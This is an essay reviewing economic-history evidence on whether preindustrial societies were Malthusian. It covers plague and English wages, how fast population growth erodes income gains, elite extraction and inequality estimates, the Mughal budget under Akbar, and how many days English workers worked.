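If the Malthusian model is right, a country with better land or better techniques should end up with more people, but its people should be no richer than people elsewhere. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011). They took population figures from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

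Larger populations may invent more, so a link between technology and population density could arise because density improved technology. The study therefore measured technology by the number of years since most people in a territory had taken up farming. Early farmers had a head start in technology because they could feed specialists who developed writing, metalworking and states. As a further check, the study used the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication that lived in each region in prehistory. These species affected when farming began, but should have had no other effect on how many people lived there in 1500.

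For the countries with income figures, the table shows the percentage change in population density and in income per head associated with 1% more years of farming or with 1% more productive land.

| Year | Countries | Farming 1% longer: density | Farming 1% longer: income | Land 1% better: density | Land 1% better: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
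| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

All the effects on density are statistically significant, and none of the effects on income are. The evidence on density is strong because it also holds in a larger sample of 147 countries and in the check with wild species. The evidence on income is much weaker. Only 31 countries have income figures for 1500, too few to repeat the check with wild species, and 16 of them are in Europe. The margin of error is also wide enough that 1% more years of farming could have come with about 0.4% more income.

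The income figures may be a bigger problem. Nobody measured national income in 1500, so Maddison had to estimate it. If he filled the gaps by assuming that farming countries were all close to subsistence, any Malthusian pattern in the results would only reflect his assumption. Ashraf and Galor reply that Maddison suggests he did not do this, and that his figures vary a good deal between countries and over time. They also repeated the analysis with less weight on countries that shared the same income figure, and the effects on income stayed small, but figures that vary can still be wrong.

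Maddison's estimates have also drawn the opposite complaint. In *The Malthus delusion*, the economic historian Persson (2008) objects that Clark dismisses them for being inconsistent with the logic of a Malthusian economy. If a convinced Malthusian rejects the estimates for that reason, Maddison probably did not construct them to fit Malthusian theory.

A comparison between countries is weak evidence of how quickly population growth pushed living standards down, because most of these countries had farmed for thousands of years by 1500, long enough for even a very slow process to finish.

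### What the plague did to English wages

Measuring the speed requires following a single country for centuries. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) does this for England from 1250 to 1870, plotting the real wages of unskilled building workers against population, decade by decade. While technology stands still, more workers on the same land should mean lower wages, so the points should lie along one downward-sloping line. If technology improves, the points should move off that line, towards higher wages for the same population.

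Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues cut the population in half and wages rose steeply. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew about 2% per decade until 1800, and about 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860.

One estimate of how much population affected wages comes from the Black Death of 1348. Wage changes did not cause the plague, so a jump in wages soon afterwards was presumably due to the loss of workers. The estimate compares the 1340s with the 1360s and skips the 1350s, because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. It implies that each 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%.

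Population had a strong effect on wages, but wages had a much weaker effect on population. Between 1270 and 1440 real wages rose by 161%, and by the main estimate this added only about 3 percentage points per decade to population growth, with a margin of error that includes zero. However, people may have worked fewer days a year after the plague, in which case their yearly incomes rose by less than their daily wages. On that assumption, incomes rose by 70%, which added about 5 points per decade, and the effect is clearly above zero.

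Clark argues that the well-paid labourer of 1400 was living at subsistence, since the population was not growing. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that plagues and other setbacks kept pushing the population down from the early fourteenth century until about 1500. Clark's claim holds only if recurring plague counts as part of the normal death rate. If each outbreak counts as an accident, the labourer was well above subsistence, and his grandchildren could expect lower wages once the outbreaks stopped.

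### How fast a gap closes

A little algebra shows what a weak response implies. Let x be the natural logarithm of income divided by subsistence, so that x is 0 at subsistence and about 0.69 when income is twice subsistence. Suppose that income falls by a% for each 1% more people, and that the population grows each year by c times x. Then population growth lowers x by acx each year:

dx/dt = −acx, which gives x(t) = x(0) · e^(−act)

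The gap has halved when e^(−act) = 1/2, which happens after

t = ln 2 / (ac) years.

For example, if a = 0.5, as in the earlier square-root example, and c = 0.01, a population with twice the subsistence income grows by about 0.7% a year. The gap then halves in 0.693 / 0.005, or about 139 years. A population that starts at twice the subsistence income is still 41% above subsistence after 139 years and 19% above it after 278.

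Now suppose that technology also improves, and would raise income by a fraction g each year if the population stayed the same. Then

dx/dt = g − acx

and x stops changing at g / (ac). With g = 0.001, or 0.1% a year, this is 0.2, and income stays about 22% above subsistence. At that level the population grows by 0.2% a year, which lowers income by 0.1% a year and exactly cancels the improvement in technology. People stay better off than subsistence for as long as the progress continues, even though their numbers never stop growing.

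I chose these values of a and c for convenience, but the published estimates for England are of the same order. Bouscasse and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of England from 1540 on, one by Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson and one by Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each half-life, again with g at 0.1% a year.

| Estimate | Years for a gap to halve | Income above subsistence with steady progress |
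|---|---|---|
| Illustration (a = 0.5, c = 0.01) | 139 | 22% |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, days worked vary | 115 | 18% |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, days worked constant | 356 | 67% |
| Lee and Anderson | 107 | 17% |
| Crafts and Mills | 431 | 86% |

Bouscasse and colleagues derive a formula of the same form. By their estimates, productivity growth of 3% per decade would eventually double the wage compared with no growth, and 6% would quadruple it. Wages would approach these levels as slowly as they return to normal after a plague.

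Before 1600, though, progress was much slower. DeLong estimates that world technology grew 4% per century between 3000 BC and AD 1500, or about 0.04% a year. That rate would keep income only 8% above subsistence with the illustrative a and c, and about 23% above it with the 356-year half-life. Steady progress could have given ancient and medieval farmers slightly more than subsistence, but it does not explain incomes several times that level.

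### What the sceptics have found

Persson thinks preindustrial incomes were well above bare subsistence, which he puts at about $400 a year in 1990 dollars. Conservative estimates for the Roman Empire are more than twice that, and optimistic ones are four or five times as high. Estimates for England in 1688 are about 3.5 times subsistence, and most historians think the Netherlands was richer still.

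These are averages, so they include the rich. Persson also compares them with roughly the least a person can live on, rather than with the income at which a population holds steady. So his figures don't show that population growth no longer worked as Malthus described.

Persson's argument from cities is better. Suppose the share of people living in towns rises from 5% to 20%, townspeople go from earning twice as much as country people to four times as much, and people spend 0.4% more on food for each 1% rise in income. He calculates that output per farm worker must then have more than tripled, or a bit more than doubled if the country imported a tenth of its food. He considers these numbers plausible for many parts of Europe after the eleventh century. Farm workers were clearly producing much more than before, although they may not have kept much of the increase.

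Persson also points out that Clark's own tests on English data give the Malthusian model little support. Births rose with income, but the effect was not statistically significant, and deaths, if anything, rose with income too, when the model predicts they should fall. Persson asks why a couple with extra money would have another child when they could spend it on the children they had or on something else. One answer is DeLong's point that widows needed a surviving son, though this should apply less well to north-western Europe, where many women never married.

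Newer estimates of national output also look less Malthusian than wages do. *The Three Horsemen of Riches* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2013) cites a finding by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues that British output per head rose by about a third around 1350 and then stayed at that level until the eighteenth century. Wages fell a long way over part of that period. Both can be true if labourers worked more days to make up for lower daily pay, or if landlords took a larger share of output. Similarly, Persson suggests that the earlier rise in wages may have come partly from labourers' stronger bargaining position after the plague.

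The historian at ACOUP thinks societies rarely reached the Malthusian ceiling, and notes in support that after farming began, world population never stopped growing for long. He adds that people can become more comfortable without getting any more food. A family eating 3,000 calories a day is more comfortable in a plastered house with a tiled roof, plenty of pots and clean water from an aqueduct than in a mud hut with a thatched roof and no pottery. If better farming lets a society feed more potters and builders, ordinary people may get some of what those workers make, even after population growth has brought the grain per person back to where it was.

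### Why a slow force can still win

A defender of Malthus can accept nearly all of this. Even with a half-life of 356 years, an income gap that opened in 3000 BC would have halved more than twelve times by AD 1500, leaving almost nothing. That fits Ashraf and Galor's finding that countries with thousands of years of extra farming behind them had far more people but roughly the same incomes.

The Malthusian model also fits the golden ages of ancient Rome, Song China and seventeenth-century Holland, which critics have used as evidence against it. Bouscasse and colleagues answer that a few centuries of modest progress can raise wages several times over when population responds this slowly. Once progress falters, wages drift back down over several more centuries. DeLong's simulation, with its 500 good years and its crash, behaves in much the same way.

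The sceptics and the defenders are therefore mostly talking about different lengths of time. The slow pressure of population growth on living standards is what matters for the history of technology since 3000 BC, but it may hardly have mattered for a monastery that lasted 400 years.

The response may not have been equally weak everywhere, however. The English estimates come from people who usually had more food than they needed to avoid hunger. In *The Invisible Cliff*, Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014) model farmers who settle an empty region. For a long time they have surplus food, and birth and death rates stay constant. Then food runs short, death rates rise and birth rates fall within a brief period, and the population stays hungry indefinitely. People in such a society could keep customs that used a lot of resources for centuries with no sign of pressure, then have to give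 them up within a few generations.

### How plague, war and cities made survivors richer

In the standard model, a plague raises living standards only temporarily, but in parts of Europe the gains seem to have lasted. The model assumes that death rates fall as people get richer, as they usually do. Voigtländer and Voth explain the lasting gains by arguing that in Europe after 1350, death rates rose with income over some range of incomes.

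The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, and English wages roughly doubled. People who earn more spend a smaller share of their income on grain and a larger share on goods like cloth, which townspeople mostly made. So towns grew, and they were so filthy that far more people died in them than were born. Higher incomes also gave princes more to tax, and the princes spent the money on war. Between 1500 and 1800 the great powers were at war in nine years out of ten, on average, and their armies killed mostly by spreading disease. Merchants spread disease too, and the number of plague outbreaks more than quadrupled between the fourteenth century and the 1630s.

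When deaths rise in this way, the population can hold steady at two different incomes, a low one with fewer deaths and a high one with more. After a small epidemic, wages drift back to the low level. But if an epidemic is large enough to push wages past a threshold, the extra deaths that follow keep the population down and wages high.

China also suffered from plague in the fourteenth century, but Voigtländer and Voth think that its wages had to fall back because its cities were much healthier and it usually had one government instead of dozens at war. With plausible numbers, their model produces most of Europe's rise in incomes and urbanization by 1700 without any new technology. That makes the explanation possible but does not rule out others. Italy is hard to explain this way, because it had big cities, wars and terrible plagues, yet its craftsmen lost the wage gains that craftsmen in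 north-western Europe kept.

Even if the theory is right, it gives little reason to expect much slack. Survivors could afford more cloth and meat, and the population could stay steady without anyone giving these up. But much of the surplus went to princes, who spent it fighting each other.

### What late marriage did

People in north-western Europe also kept births down by marrying late or not at all. Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *How the West "Invented" Fertility Restriction*, report that English women in the early modern period first married at 25 on average, and that 17.5% never married. Married couples had children about as fast as biology allowed, but late marriage and non-marriage still prevented between 25% and 40% of possible births among Europeans west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste. People also married later when times were hard, so hardship reduced births as well as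 increasing deaths.

The formula for the speed of return can also be used to estimate how much this could matter. Suppose late marriage lowers births by 5 a year for every 1,000 people. For the population to hold steady again, income has to rise until c times x equals 0.005. With c = 0.01, x is 0.5, and subsistence income is about 65% higher. If the population had responded more strongly to income, with c = 0.05, the same custom would have raised subsistence income by only about 11%. Customs and diseases therefore change subsistence income more when births and deaths respond weakly to income.

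Voigtländer and Voth think the Black Death also caused late marriage. With so few people left, landowners turned fields into pasture, which offered more work for women. Many women became live-in farm servants, who had to stay single to keep their jobs. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that English women would have married more than four years earlier without this kind of farming. Edwards and Ogilvie reject this explanation in *Did the Black Death Cause Economic Development by "Inventing" Fertility Restriction?*, arguing that women could do pastoral work without staying unmarried and that historians disagree about whether late marriage began after the plague. Late marriage would have raised incomes whatever its origin.

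### How slowly births select against a luxury

If extra income led to few extra children, then groups that spent income on other things would have had only slightly fewer children. That would slow the takeover by thrifty groups that Alexander describes.

Suppose most people in a region spend a tenth of their income on festivals, and a thrifty group spends that tenth on food and other necessities. The thrifty group lives as if it were about 11% richer. With c = 0.01, it grows about 0.1% a year faster than its neighbours, so it takes about 4,400 years to go from 1% of the population to half. With c = 0.003, roughly the lower English estimate, it takes about 14,500 years. Festivals that used up a tenth of everyone's income could therefore have lasted from the first cities to the Industrial Revolution without the faster growth of thrifty groups doing much to remove them.

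This calculation assumes that population growth responds as weakly to differences in income between neighbouring families as it does to changes in a whole country's income. That may well be wrong, because Clark found that rich people in England left more surviving children than poor people, and a family that could outbid its neighbours for land may have gained much more than the national figures suggest. If the response within a village was five times as strong as in the illustration, the thrifty group would need only about 870 years.

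## How much elites took and how they kept it

Population growth pushes wages down, but it also makes land more valuable, so landowners gain from the same crowding that keeps labourers poor.

Each extra worker on a piece of land adds less than the one before. A landlord won't pay anyone more than the last worker adds, and he keeps the rest as rent. In the square-root example with A at 10,000, a population of 10,000 produces 1,000,000, or 100 each, but one more worker would add only about 50. So each worker is paid 50, and landowners get the other 500,000. If the population grows to 40,000, output doubles to 2,000,000, wages fall to 25 each, and rents double to 1,000,000. Because rents have doubled and labour costs half as much, landowners can hire four times as many soldiers, servants or musicians as before.

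If 25 is subsistence, the population stops growing there, and landowners keep collecting half of everything. *Land rental values and the agrarian economy* (Clark 2002) uses rents on charity-owned land to show that income in England moved rapidly from wages to landowners around 1600 and again around 1800, both times when the population was growing.

A ruler with an army can take the same surplus as tax or tribute. Milanovic (2024), in *How rich were the rich?*, studied societies from Athens in 330 BC to Mexico in 1940. He found that the richest class owed its position to land, control of the government, capital, or belonging to a nation that had conquered the country, and in no case mainly to skill or enterprise.

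### The greatest inequality a poor society can have

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in income between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income, and close to 1 if one person in a large society has all the income.

A poor society can't get close to 1, because most of its people would starve. Suppose a fraction e of the population belongs to an elite, everyone else gets exactly the subsistence income s, and the average income is m. The others then receive (1 − e)s/m of all income, and the elite receives the rest. With only two classes, and equal incomes within each, the Gini coefficient is the elite's share of income minus its share of the population:

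G = 1 − (1 − e)s/m − e = (1 − e)(1 − s/m)

As the elite becomes tiny, e approaches 0 and the greatest possible Gini coefficient approaches

1 − s/m.

Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, call this limit the inequality possibility frontier. In their example, 99 people live on 10 units each and one rich person has 60, so the Gini coefficient is about 0.05. If total income grows from 1,050 to 2,000 and the rich person takes the whole increase, the Gini coefficient rises to about 0.5.

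The extraction ratio is the measured Gini coefficient divided by the limit. If average income is twice subsistence, the limit is 0.5, so a society with a measured Gini coefficient of 0.4 has an extraction ratio of 80%.

### What the estimates show

Milanovic and colleagues calculated this ratio for 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947. They set subsistence at $300 a year in 1990 dollars, roughly what it takes to stay alive. Average incomes ranged from 1.5 to 6.8 times that amount.

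The preindustrial societies had an average Gini coefficient of 0.46, not much higher than the 0.41 of the modern countries in the same places. But modern countries are so much richer that they could be far more unequal than they are. The average extraction ratio was 77% for the preindustrial societies and 44% for the modern ones. The ratio was about 40% in the United States in 2000 and 28% in Sweden. Even in Brazil and South Africa, known for their inequality, it was only a little over 60%.

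Milanovic's later study gives lower ratios for most of the same societies and also estimates the share of income that went to the richest 1%.

| Society | Gini, 2011 study | Extraction ratio, 2011 study | Extraction ratio, 2024 study | Income share of top 1%, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 0.39 | 75% | 50% | 16% |
| Byzantium, 1000 | 0.41 | 94% | 68% | 31% |
| England, 1290 | 0.37 | 69% | 38% | 6% |
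| Tuscany, 1427 | 0.46 | 67% | 51% | 13% |
| England, 1688 | 0.45 | 57% | 52% | 9% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 0.49 | 113% | 54% | 15% |
| France, 1788 | 0.56 | 76% | 67% | 17% |
| Spanish Mexico, about 1790 | 0.64 | 106% | 83% | 21% |
| Naples, 1811 | 0.28 | 54% | 44% | 12% |
| China, 1880 | 0.25 | 55% | 36% | 21% |

Most of these figures come from social tables, which list the classes of a society with the size and average income of each. Gregory King's table for England in 1688 has 31 classes, from lords down to paupers and vagrants. Social tables leave out differences within a class, so they tend to understate inequality. The table for China, for example, has only three classes and puts 98% of the population in the poorest. Whoever draws up a table also has to decide which classes matter. But the very rich are hard to overlook, so the tables should be better evidence about them than about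 differences among peasants.

The estimates of average income are probably a bigger problem. Rome's Gini coefficient is the same in both studies, but its extraction ratio falls from 75% to 50% because the later ratio implies an average income of about $1,400 instead of $630. Mughal India's original ratio of 113% would have required many people to live on less than they needed to survive. Milanovic and colleagues suggested measurement error as one explanation, and the revised ratio of 54% makes this look right.

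Our World in Data's *How unequal were pre-industrial societies?* concludes from the earlier figures that many of these societies were as unequal as they could have been. An early VoxEU summary of only 14 societies gave a median ratio of 94%. The 53 ratios in the 2024 study average about 56%. Preindustrial elites still seem to have come closer to the limit than modern ones do, but by much less than the first estimates implied. *Accounting for uncertainty and bias in archaeological and historical evidence* (Fochesato and Bowles 2026) warns that evidence on past wealth inequality is uncertain by a substantial but unknown amount. Evidence on past incomes seems at least as uncertain.

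### How much of the surplus went to the top

The extraction ratio rises when farmers earn more than labourers as well as when the elite takes more, though it is often described as the elite's share of the surplus. In England in 1801 the ratio was 57%, but the richest 1% received only about 9% of all income.

A more direct method is to compare the income of the richest 1% with everything produced above bare subsistence. *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires* (Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel) gives figures for three empires. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

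| Empire | Average income as a multiple of the bare minimum | Income share of top 1% | Share of income above the minimum that went to top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, about 165 | 3.0 | 19% | 28% |
| Han China, about 2 | 2.5 | 26% | 43% |
| Aztec, about 1492 | 2.3 | 42% | 74% |

These shares are probably too low. Subsistence was higher than the bare minimum, so the true surplus was smaller, and the elite's share of it was larger. Raising subsistence from $300 to $400 raises Rome's extraction ratio in this study from 69% to 83%.

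A few people held a very large surplus, even though most of the population was poor. How much of it they could spend as they liked depended on what they had to do to keep it.

### What power cost

An elite that takes too much may provoke a revolt. Milanovic and colleagues mention rebellion and the cost of policing as reasons why elites left some of the surplus with the poor. Alfani and colleagues note that the Aztec provinces that rebelled and joined the Spaniards were the ones that had faced heavier extraction. They also think high extraction made Han China less able to survive the famines and floods that historians usually blame for its peasant revolts. If they are right, leaving peasants some of their grain also helped elites stay in power.

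Rulers also had to deal with other rich people. The Romans gave provincial elites a place in the administration. At least six times, the Han emperors instead forced wealthy families to move to the region around the capital, where they were less of a threat.

Enough records survive from the Mughal Empire in India to show roughly what its ruler spent money on. Richards's *The Mughal Empire* (1993) gives a budget for 1595–96, under the emperor Akbar, based on Shireen Moosvi's reconstruction.

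| Use | Million rupees | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the officers' cavalry and musketeers | 51.0 | 51% |
| Officers' personal salaries | 20.7 | 21% |
| Officers' allowance for horses, elephants and other animals | 9.3 | 9% |
| The emperor's own troops, stables and arsenal | 9.0 | 9% |
| The imperial household, including the harem and building | 4.7 | 5% |
| Left over | 4.4 | 4% |

About 70% of the revenue went directly to soldiers, their animals and their weapons. The emperor's household was famous for its luxury and had thousands of dependents, but it used less than 5%. The surplus also had a military use, since Akbar more than once sent treasure to armies in the field. When he died in 1605, his treasuries held coin and bullion worth about a year and a half of revenue.

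The personal salaries are harder to classify. In 1595 the empire had 1,823 ranked officers, who commanded at least 141,000 cavalrymen. The officers' personal salaries averaged about 11,300 rupees a year, roughly 47 times a cavalryman's standard pay. They spent the money on banquets, music, poetry and harems with hundreds of maidservants, but also on running large households and managing the land taxes that funded their salaries.

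Akbar needed his nobles because they recruited and led most of his army, and he preferred to keep them loyal with generous pay rather than force. He also kept them dependent on him. He alone decided their ranks, he could move them to any province, and his officials might transfer a noble's right to collect taxes to someone else after two or three years. When a noble died, part of his estate could go to the emperor.

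Akbar had to pay his generals to stay in power. If he had cut a general's salary, the general might have joined a rival. But the general could spend some of that salary on poets without losing his command, so money that a ruler has to spend can still be slack for the man he pays. Saving the money might not have done the general much good, since he could not count on leaving it to his sons.

Private consumption comes to about 26% of revenue if we count all personal salaries and the whole imperial household. The true figure is lower, since some of this money paid for administration and for displays that helped nobles keep their rank. The budget leaves out whatever local landed families kept before taxes reached the empire, and those families had their own armed men to feed.

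### Surplus that became children

Rich people could also spend their surplus on raising more children. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, studied Englishmen's wills from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest had about twice as many surviving children as the poorest.

Clark and Cummins, in *Malthus to Modernity*, extended this to 14,865 wills from men who died between 1500 and 1914. They counted the children each man mentioned, added children who had died but left grandchildren, and estimated how many daughters the earlier wills omitted. They worked out each man's wealth from the land, goods and cash he left. Rich men who married before about 1780 had more than four surviving children on average. Those who married later had three or fewer, about the same as everyone else.

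Men who left wills were richer than average, and they might also have been more likely to have children to provide for. To check this, Clark and Cummins compared 47 men who left wills in 1862 with 48 who did not, and found almost the same average number of children, 1.98 and 2.02 respectively. This suggests little such bias in 1862, but men may have had different reasons for writing wills in 1600.

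Other evidence is mixed. Clark and Cummins cite a study of parish records that also found more children in higher-status families before 1750, though the difference was smaller. They also cite T. H. Hollingsworth, who found that English ducal families generally had fewer surviving children than average between 1350 and 1729. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2017), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, include people who never married or had no children and conclude that the middle class had the reproductive advantage. These findings may be compatible, because most of the wealthier men in the wills were farmers, merchants and gentry rather than great lords.

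If the rich had twice as many children as they needed to replace themselves, many of those children had to become poorer. Suppose 100 rich couples have four surviving children each, and the number of rich households stays at 100. Even if the 400 children all marry each other, they form 200 couples, and 100 of those couples have to live in poorer households. In *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe*, Clark infers that downward mobility was substantial, and thinks it spread the culture, and perhaps the genes, of economically successful people.

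Money spent on raising these children was not slack, since it helped the family multiply. But having more children could make the family less powerful. If a couple divides its land equally among four children, and each marries someone with the same inheritance, every new household has half as much land as the parents had. If each generation does the same, households in the third generation after the couple have an eighth as much.

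Raising children can't have used up most of the largest fortunes. A man with twenty times a labourer's income could spend a labourer's whole income on each of two extra children and still keep 90% of his own. The dukes, who were the richest, seem to have spent the smallest share of their income on large families.

### How much of it was slack

The Mughal budget fits the view that elites had to spend most of their surplus on staying in power, but the Roman figures fit it much less well. Alfani and colleagues put Roman taxes at about 5–7% of the empire's output and estimate that the army took about two-thirds of public spending. If the state spent about what it collected, the army used 3–5% of output, while the richest 1% received 19%. Even if the richest 1% had paid for the entire army a second time from their own income, they would still have had about 14% of output.

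Secure property explains much of the difference. A Roman senator had to own property worth at least a million sesterces, which brought in about 50,000 a year. He could spend all of that income on dinner parties and still own the property the next year, whereas a labourer who spent all his income on parties would starve. A thriftier senator might become richer, but he could get the first senator's land only if the first senator sold it or lost it by force.

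This is an important exception to Alexander's argument. A landowner needs someone to protect his land, but protection was cheap in Rome because one army defended an enormous territory. A Mughal noble had no such security because his income depended on the emperor's favour.

Some of the Roman elite's private spending was not slack, because towns relied on their richest citizens to help pay for the common welfare, and a man who refused might have lost influence. But it would take a lot of such spending to use up 14% of everything the empire produced. Unless most of that 14% bought political support, the elite's slack was probably several times the cost of the army that protected them. They could keep it only as long as that army could stop outsiders from taking their land.

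## How much leisure working people had

A labourer had no rents and little to spend except his time, so if he had any slack, much of it was probably days when he did not work. A man who works 200 days a year when he could work 300 gives up a third of his possible income.

Suppose a year's food, clothes and fuel for a labourer's family cost 200 days' wages, and he can find work on 300 days. He can use the 100 spare days to rest or to earn money for extra goods. If prices rise by a quarter and his wage stays the same, the same supplies cost 250 days' wages and he has 50 spare days. If prices rise by half, he has none. The spare days therefore also insure the family against a bad harvest, as long as he can find extra work when bread is expensive.

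### How historians estimate the working year

Before factories, few employers recorded how many days anyone worked. They mostly paid for finished work rather than for time, as Stephenson (2025) explains in *Industriousness and precarity*. Some building and estate accounts do give daily wages, so historians have looked for indirect ways to estimate the number of days worked from these.

*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf 2018) compares daily wages with 6,800 payments to English men hired by the year. In the 1450s a man hired by the year earned about 484 pence, including board and lodging, and a day labourer 3.77 pence a day. So about 128 days of day labour paid as much as a year's service. If men could move freely between the two kinds of job, day labourers should have worked about 128 days a year, since otherwise one job would have been clearly better.

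Humphries and Weisdorf's estimate is weakest in its assumption that board and lodging were worth as much as a standard basket of goods. In the 1360s, this assumed value makes up 82% of the income of a worker hired by the year. Day labourers may also have earned more over the year to make up for insecure work. Allowing for this higher pay raises the estimate for the years just after the Black Death from about 112 working days a year to between 130 and 140.

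In *Was there an 'Industrious Revolution' before the Industrial Revolution?*, Allen and Weisdorf calculate how many days a man had to work to buy the goods his family needed. Their basket contains bread, beans, beer, a little meat, linen, candles and fuel, but no tea, sugar or tobacco. They divide the cost of supplying two adults and two or three children by a day's wage. The result may differ from the number of days men actually worked.

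*Time and Work in Eighteenth-Century London* (Voth 1998) uses testimony from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Witnesses often mentioned what they were doing when they saw a crime, which gives a rough sample of how Londoners spent their time. In the 1750s, Londoners were much less likely to be at work on Sundays, on holy days, and on Mondays, which many craftsmen reputedly took off to recover from the weekend, a custom known as Saint Monday. Subtracting 52 Sundays, 52 Mondays and 53 holy days leaves 208 working days a year, each about 11 hours long. By 1800 this was true only of Sundays and seven days around the main feasts, which leaves 306 working days.

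| Period | Humphries and Weisdorf: days of labour worth a year's pay | Allen and Weisdorf: days a farm labourer needed to buy the basket | Other estimates of days worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1400s | 128 | about 150 | 165 (miners in Somerset, 1433) |
| Early 1600s | 174 | 305 (1616) | 266 (estates and households) |
| 1750s | 246 | about 250 | 208 (Londoners) |
| Early 1800s | 320 | 391 (1818) | 306 (Londoners) |

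The estimates agree fairly well that the working year was short in the fifteenth century and long by 1800. They disagree most about the early 1600s, when a farm labourer supposedly needed 305 days' wages to feed his family but worked only 174 days.

Every method of estimating working time has critics. Stephenson (2019), in *How many days a year did people work in England*, objects that the basket method assumes constant living standards, so it always produces a longer working year when prices rise faster than wages, although people might have bought less instead. Sheng argues that at least the absolute figures from Voth's method are probably unreliable, and finds that women in London did not keep Saint Monday even in the 1750s. Tiratelli (2022), in *The Working Week in the Long Nineteenth Century*, looks at which days of the week political events fell on and concludes that Saint Monday was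 still widespread in the early nineteenth century, when Voth thinks it had almost vanished.

In *The Longest Years*, Voth (2001) adds witnesses from northern England and estimates that yearly working hours rose from 2,576 in 1760 to 3,356 in 1830. The margin of error allows for a rise of between 138 and 1,422 hours, so hours very probably rose, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

Counts of paid workdays also leave out a lot of other work. Many villagers farmed their own land, and women cooked, milked cows and looked after children whether or not anyone paid them.

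### Sundays and holy days

Working people took fewer days off than the calendar of holidays suggests. *Rhythms of Work* (Whittle, Hailwood and colleagues, 2025) collects 9,650 tasks mentioned by witnesses and coroners in rural England, mostly in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. It finds a regular six-day week, with no sign of Saint Monday, the custom of taking Mondays off. About 12% of the tasks took place on a Sunday, compared with the 14% expected if tasks were spread evenly over the week.

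A count of tasks makes Sunday look more like an ordinary day than it was, because it treats feeding a cow like a day's ploughing. Men mostly gave up ploughing and carting on Sundays but still looked after animals. Women had less of a break, since children and cows needed care every day. People seem to have cared most about not working during the church service. In 1624 a Norfolk man went out on a Sunday morning to fetch a cart full of grass, heard the church bell, and went to church instead.

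Servants had less control over their time. Male servants did 15% of their recorded tasks on Sundays, compared with 10% for labourers. In 1650 a shoemaker's apprentice in Somerset said he had run away because his master made him clean shoes, pack goods and run the shop on the sabbath.

The number of holy days also depended on rulers. The English Reformation removed 49 in 1536, and the prayer book of 1561 kept 27 besides Sundays. Allen and Weisdorf suggest that the reform may have been meant to help poor people earn enough to live on. If so, some people thought the holidays were costing the poor income they needed. People did not strictly observe even the remaining holy days. Many were fair days, when traders were busier than usual.

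### Whether people chose their idle days

Much of the idleness was involuntary. Stephenson studied the records of a team of masons at St Paul's Cathedral in the 1700s. Few worked there for more than about 27 weeks a year, and they then had to find another job. Stephenson thinks they could plausibly have worked 200 to 220 days a year across all their jobs. Work was scarcer in winter, and the cathedral's own labourers worked half as many days in January as in July.

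The masons chose some of their time off. They could work six days a week but averaged 5.2, taking days off in no regular pattern. Only the foremen seem to have consistently worked all six.

Idle days in winter may not have been wasteful even for the village as a whole. Whittle and colleagues find that farm work made up about half of recorded activity in August, and that craftsmen left their trades to help. A village needed enough people to bring in the harvest, and it had to feed the same people in January, when extra field work would have produced little more grain. Many villagers did other work in winter, such as threshing, cutting wood or making things to sell, but a rival village could not have doubled its harvest by abolishing winter rest.

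The best evidence that people chose leisure comes from the decades after the Black Death. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that the working year fell from about 184 days in the 1260s to 112 in the 1360s, while daily wages more than doubled. Employers were so short of workers that lawmakers tried to force people into year-long contracts, so it is unlikely that men worked less because they could not find work. The historian Christopher Dyer, whom Allen and Weisdorf quote, thinks workers at this time aimed to earn a certain amount and stopped once they had it.

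### The industrious revolution

The economic historian Jan de Vries thinks households in England and elsewhere later gave up leisure because they wanted to buy new things, such as tea, sugar, books and clocks. He calls this the industrious revolution, because it began before factories. If he is right, people chose to give up much of the leisure they lost.

London builders fit this account best. Allen and Weisdorf estimate that the basket cost them 275 days' wages around 1600 but 140 in 1750, and other evidence suggests that they were working more than 300 days a year by then. The masons Stephenson studied probably worked far fewer days. Even at 210 days, a builder would have earned 70 days' wages beyond the cost of the basket. This surplus would be smaller if builders took home less than the recorded wages. Stephenson argues that many of those wages were what employers paid contractors for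 labour.

Farm labourers had a much harder time. The number of days they needed to work to buy the same basket rose from about 180 to 305 between 1536 and 1616, and from about 250 to 391 between 1750 and 1818. Because 391 days is more than a year, a labourer's wife and children had to earn money too. Allen and Weisdorf conclude that farm labourers worked more because they were poor, and see no sign that they were buying many new goods.

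Humphries and Weisdorf are more optimistic about incomes. They estimate that a man's yearly earnings could buy about 28% more in the 1770s than in the 1450s, but that he worked 303 days a year instead of 128, leaving 175 fewer days for other activities. They leave open whether people worked more because they wanted the extra goods, had more children to feed, or had lost other ways of making a living.

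Voth's later study also estimates the value of the lost leisure. Consumption per person grew by about 0.38% a year between 1760 and 1831, but by only about 0.05% after subtracting that value.

### Foragers and farmers

People may have lost leisure much earlier, when they took up farming. In the 1960s the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers the "original affluent society", arguing that they wanted few things and could get them with little work. Critics replied that the evidence left out much of the time foragers spent preparing food and making tools, and that many foragers often went hungry.

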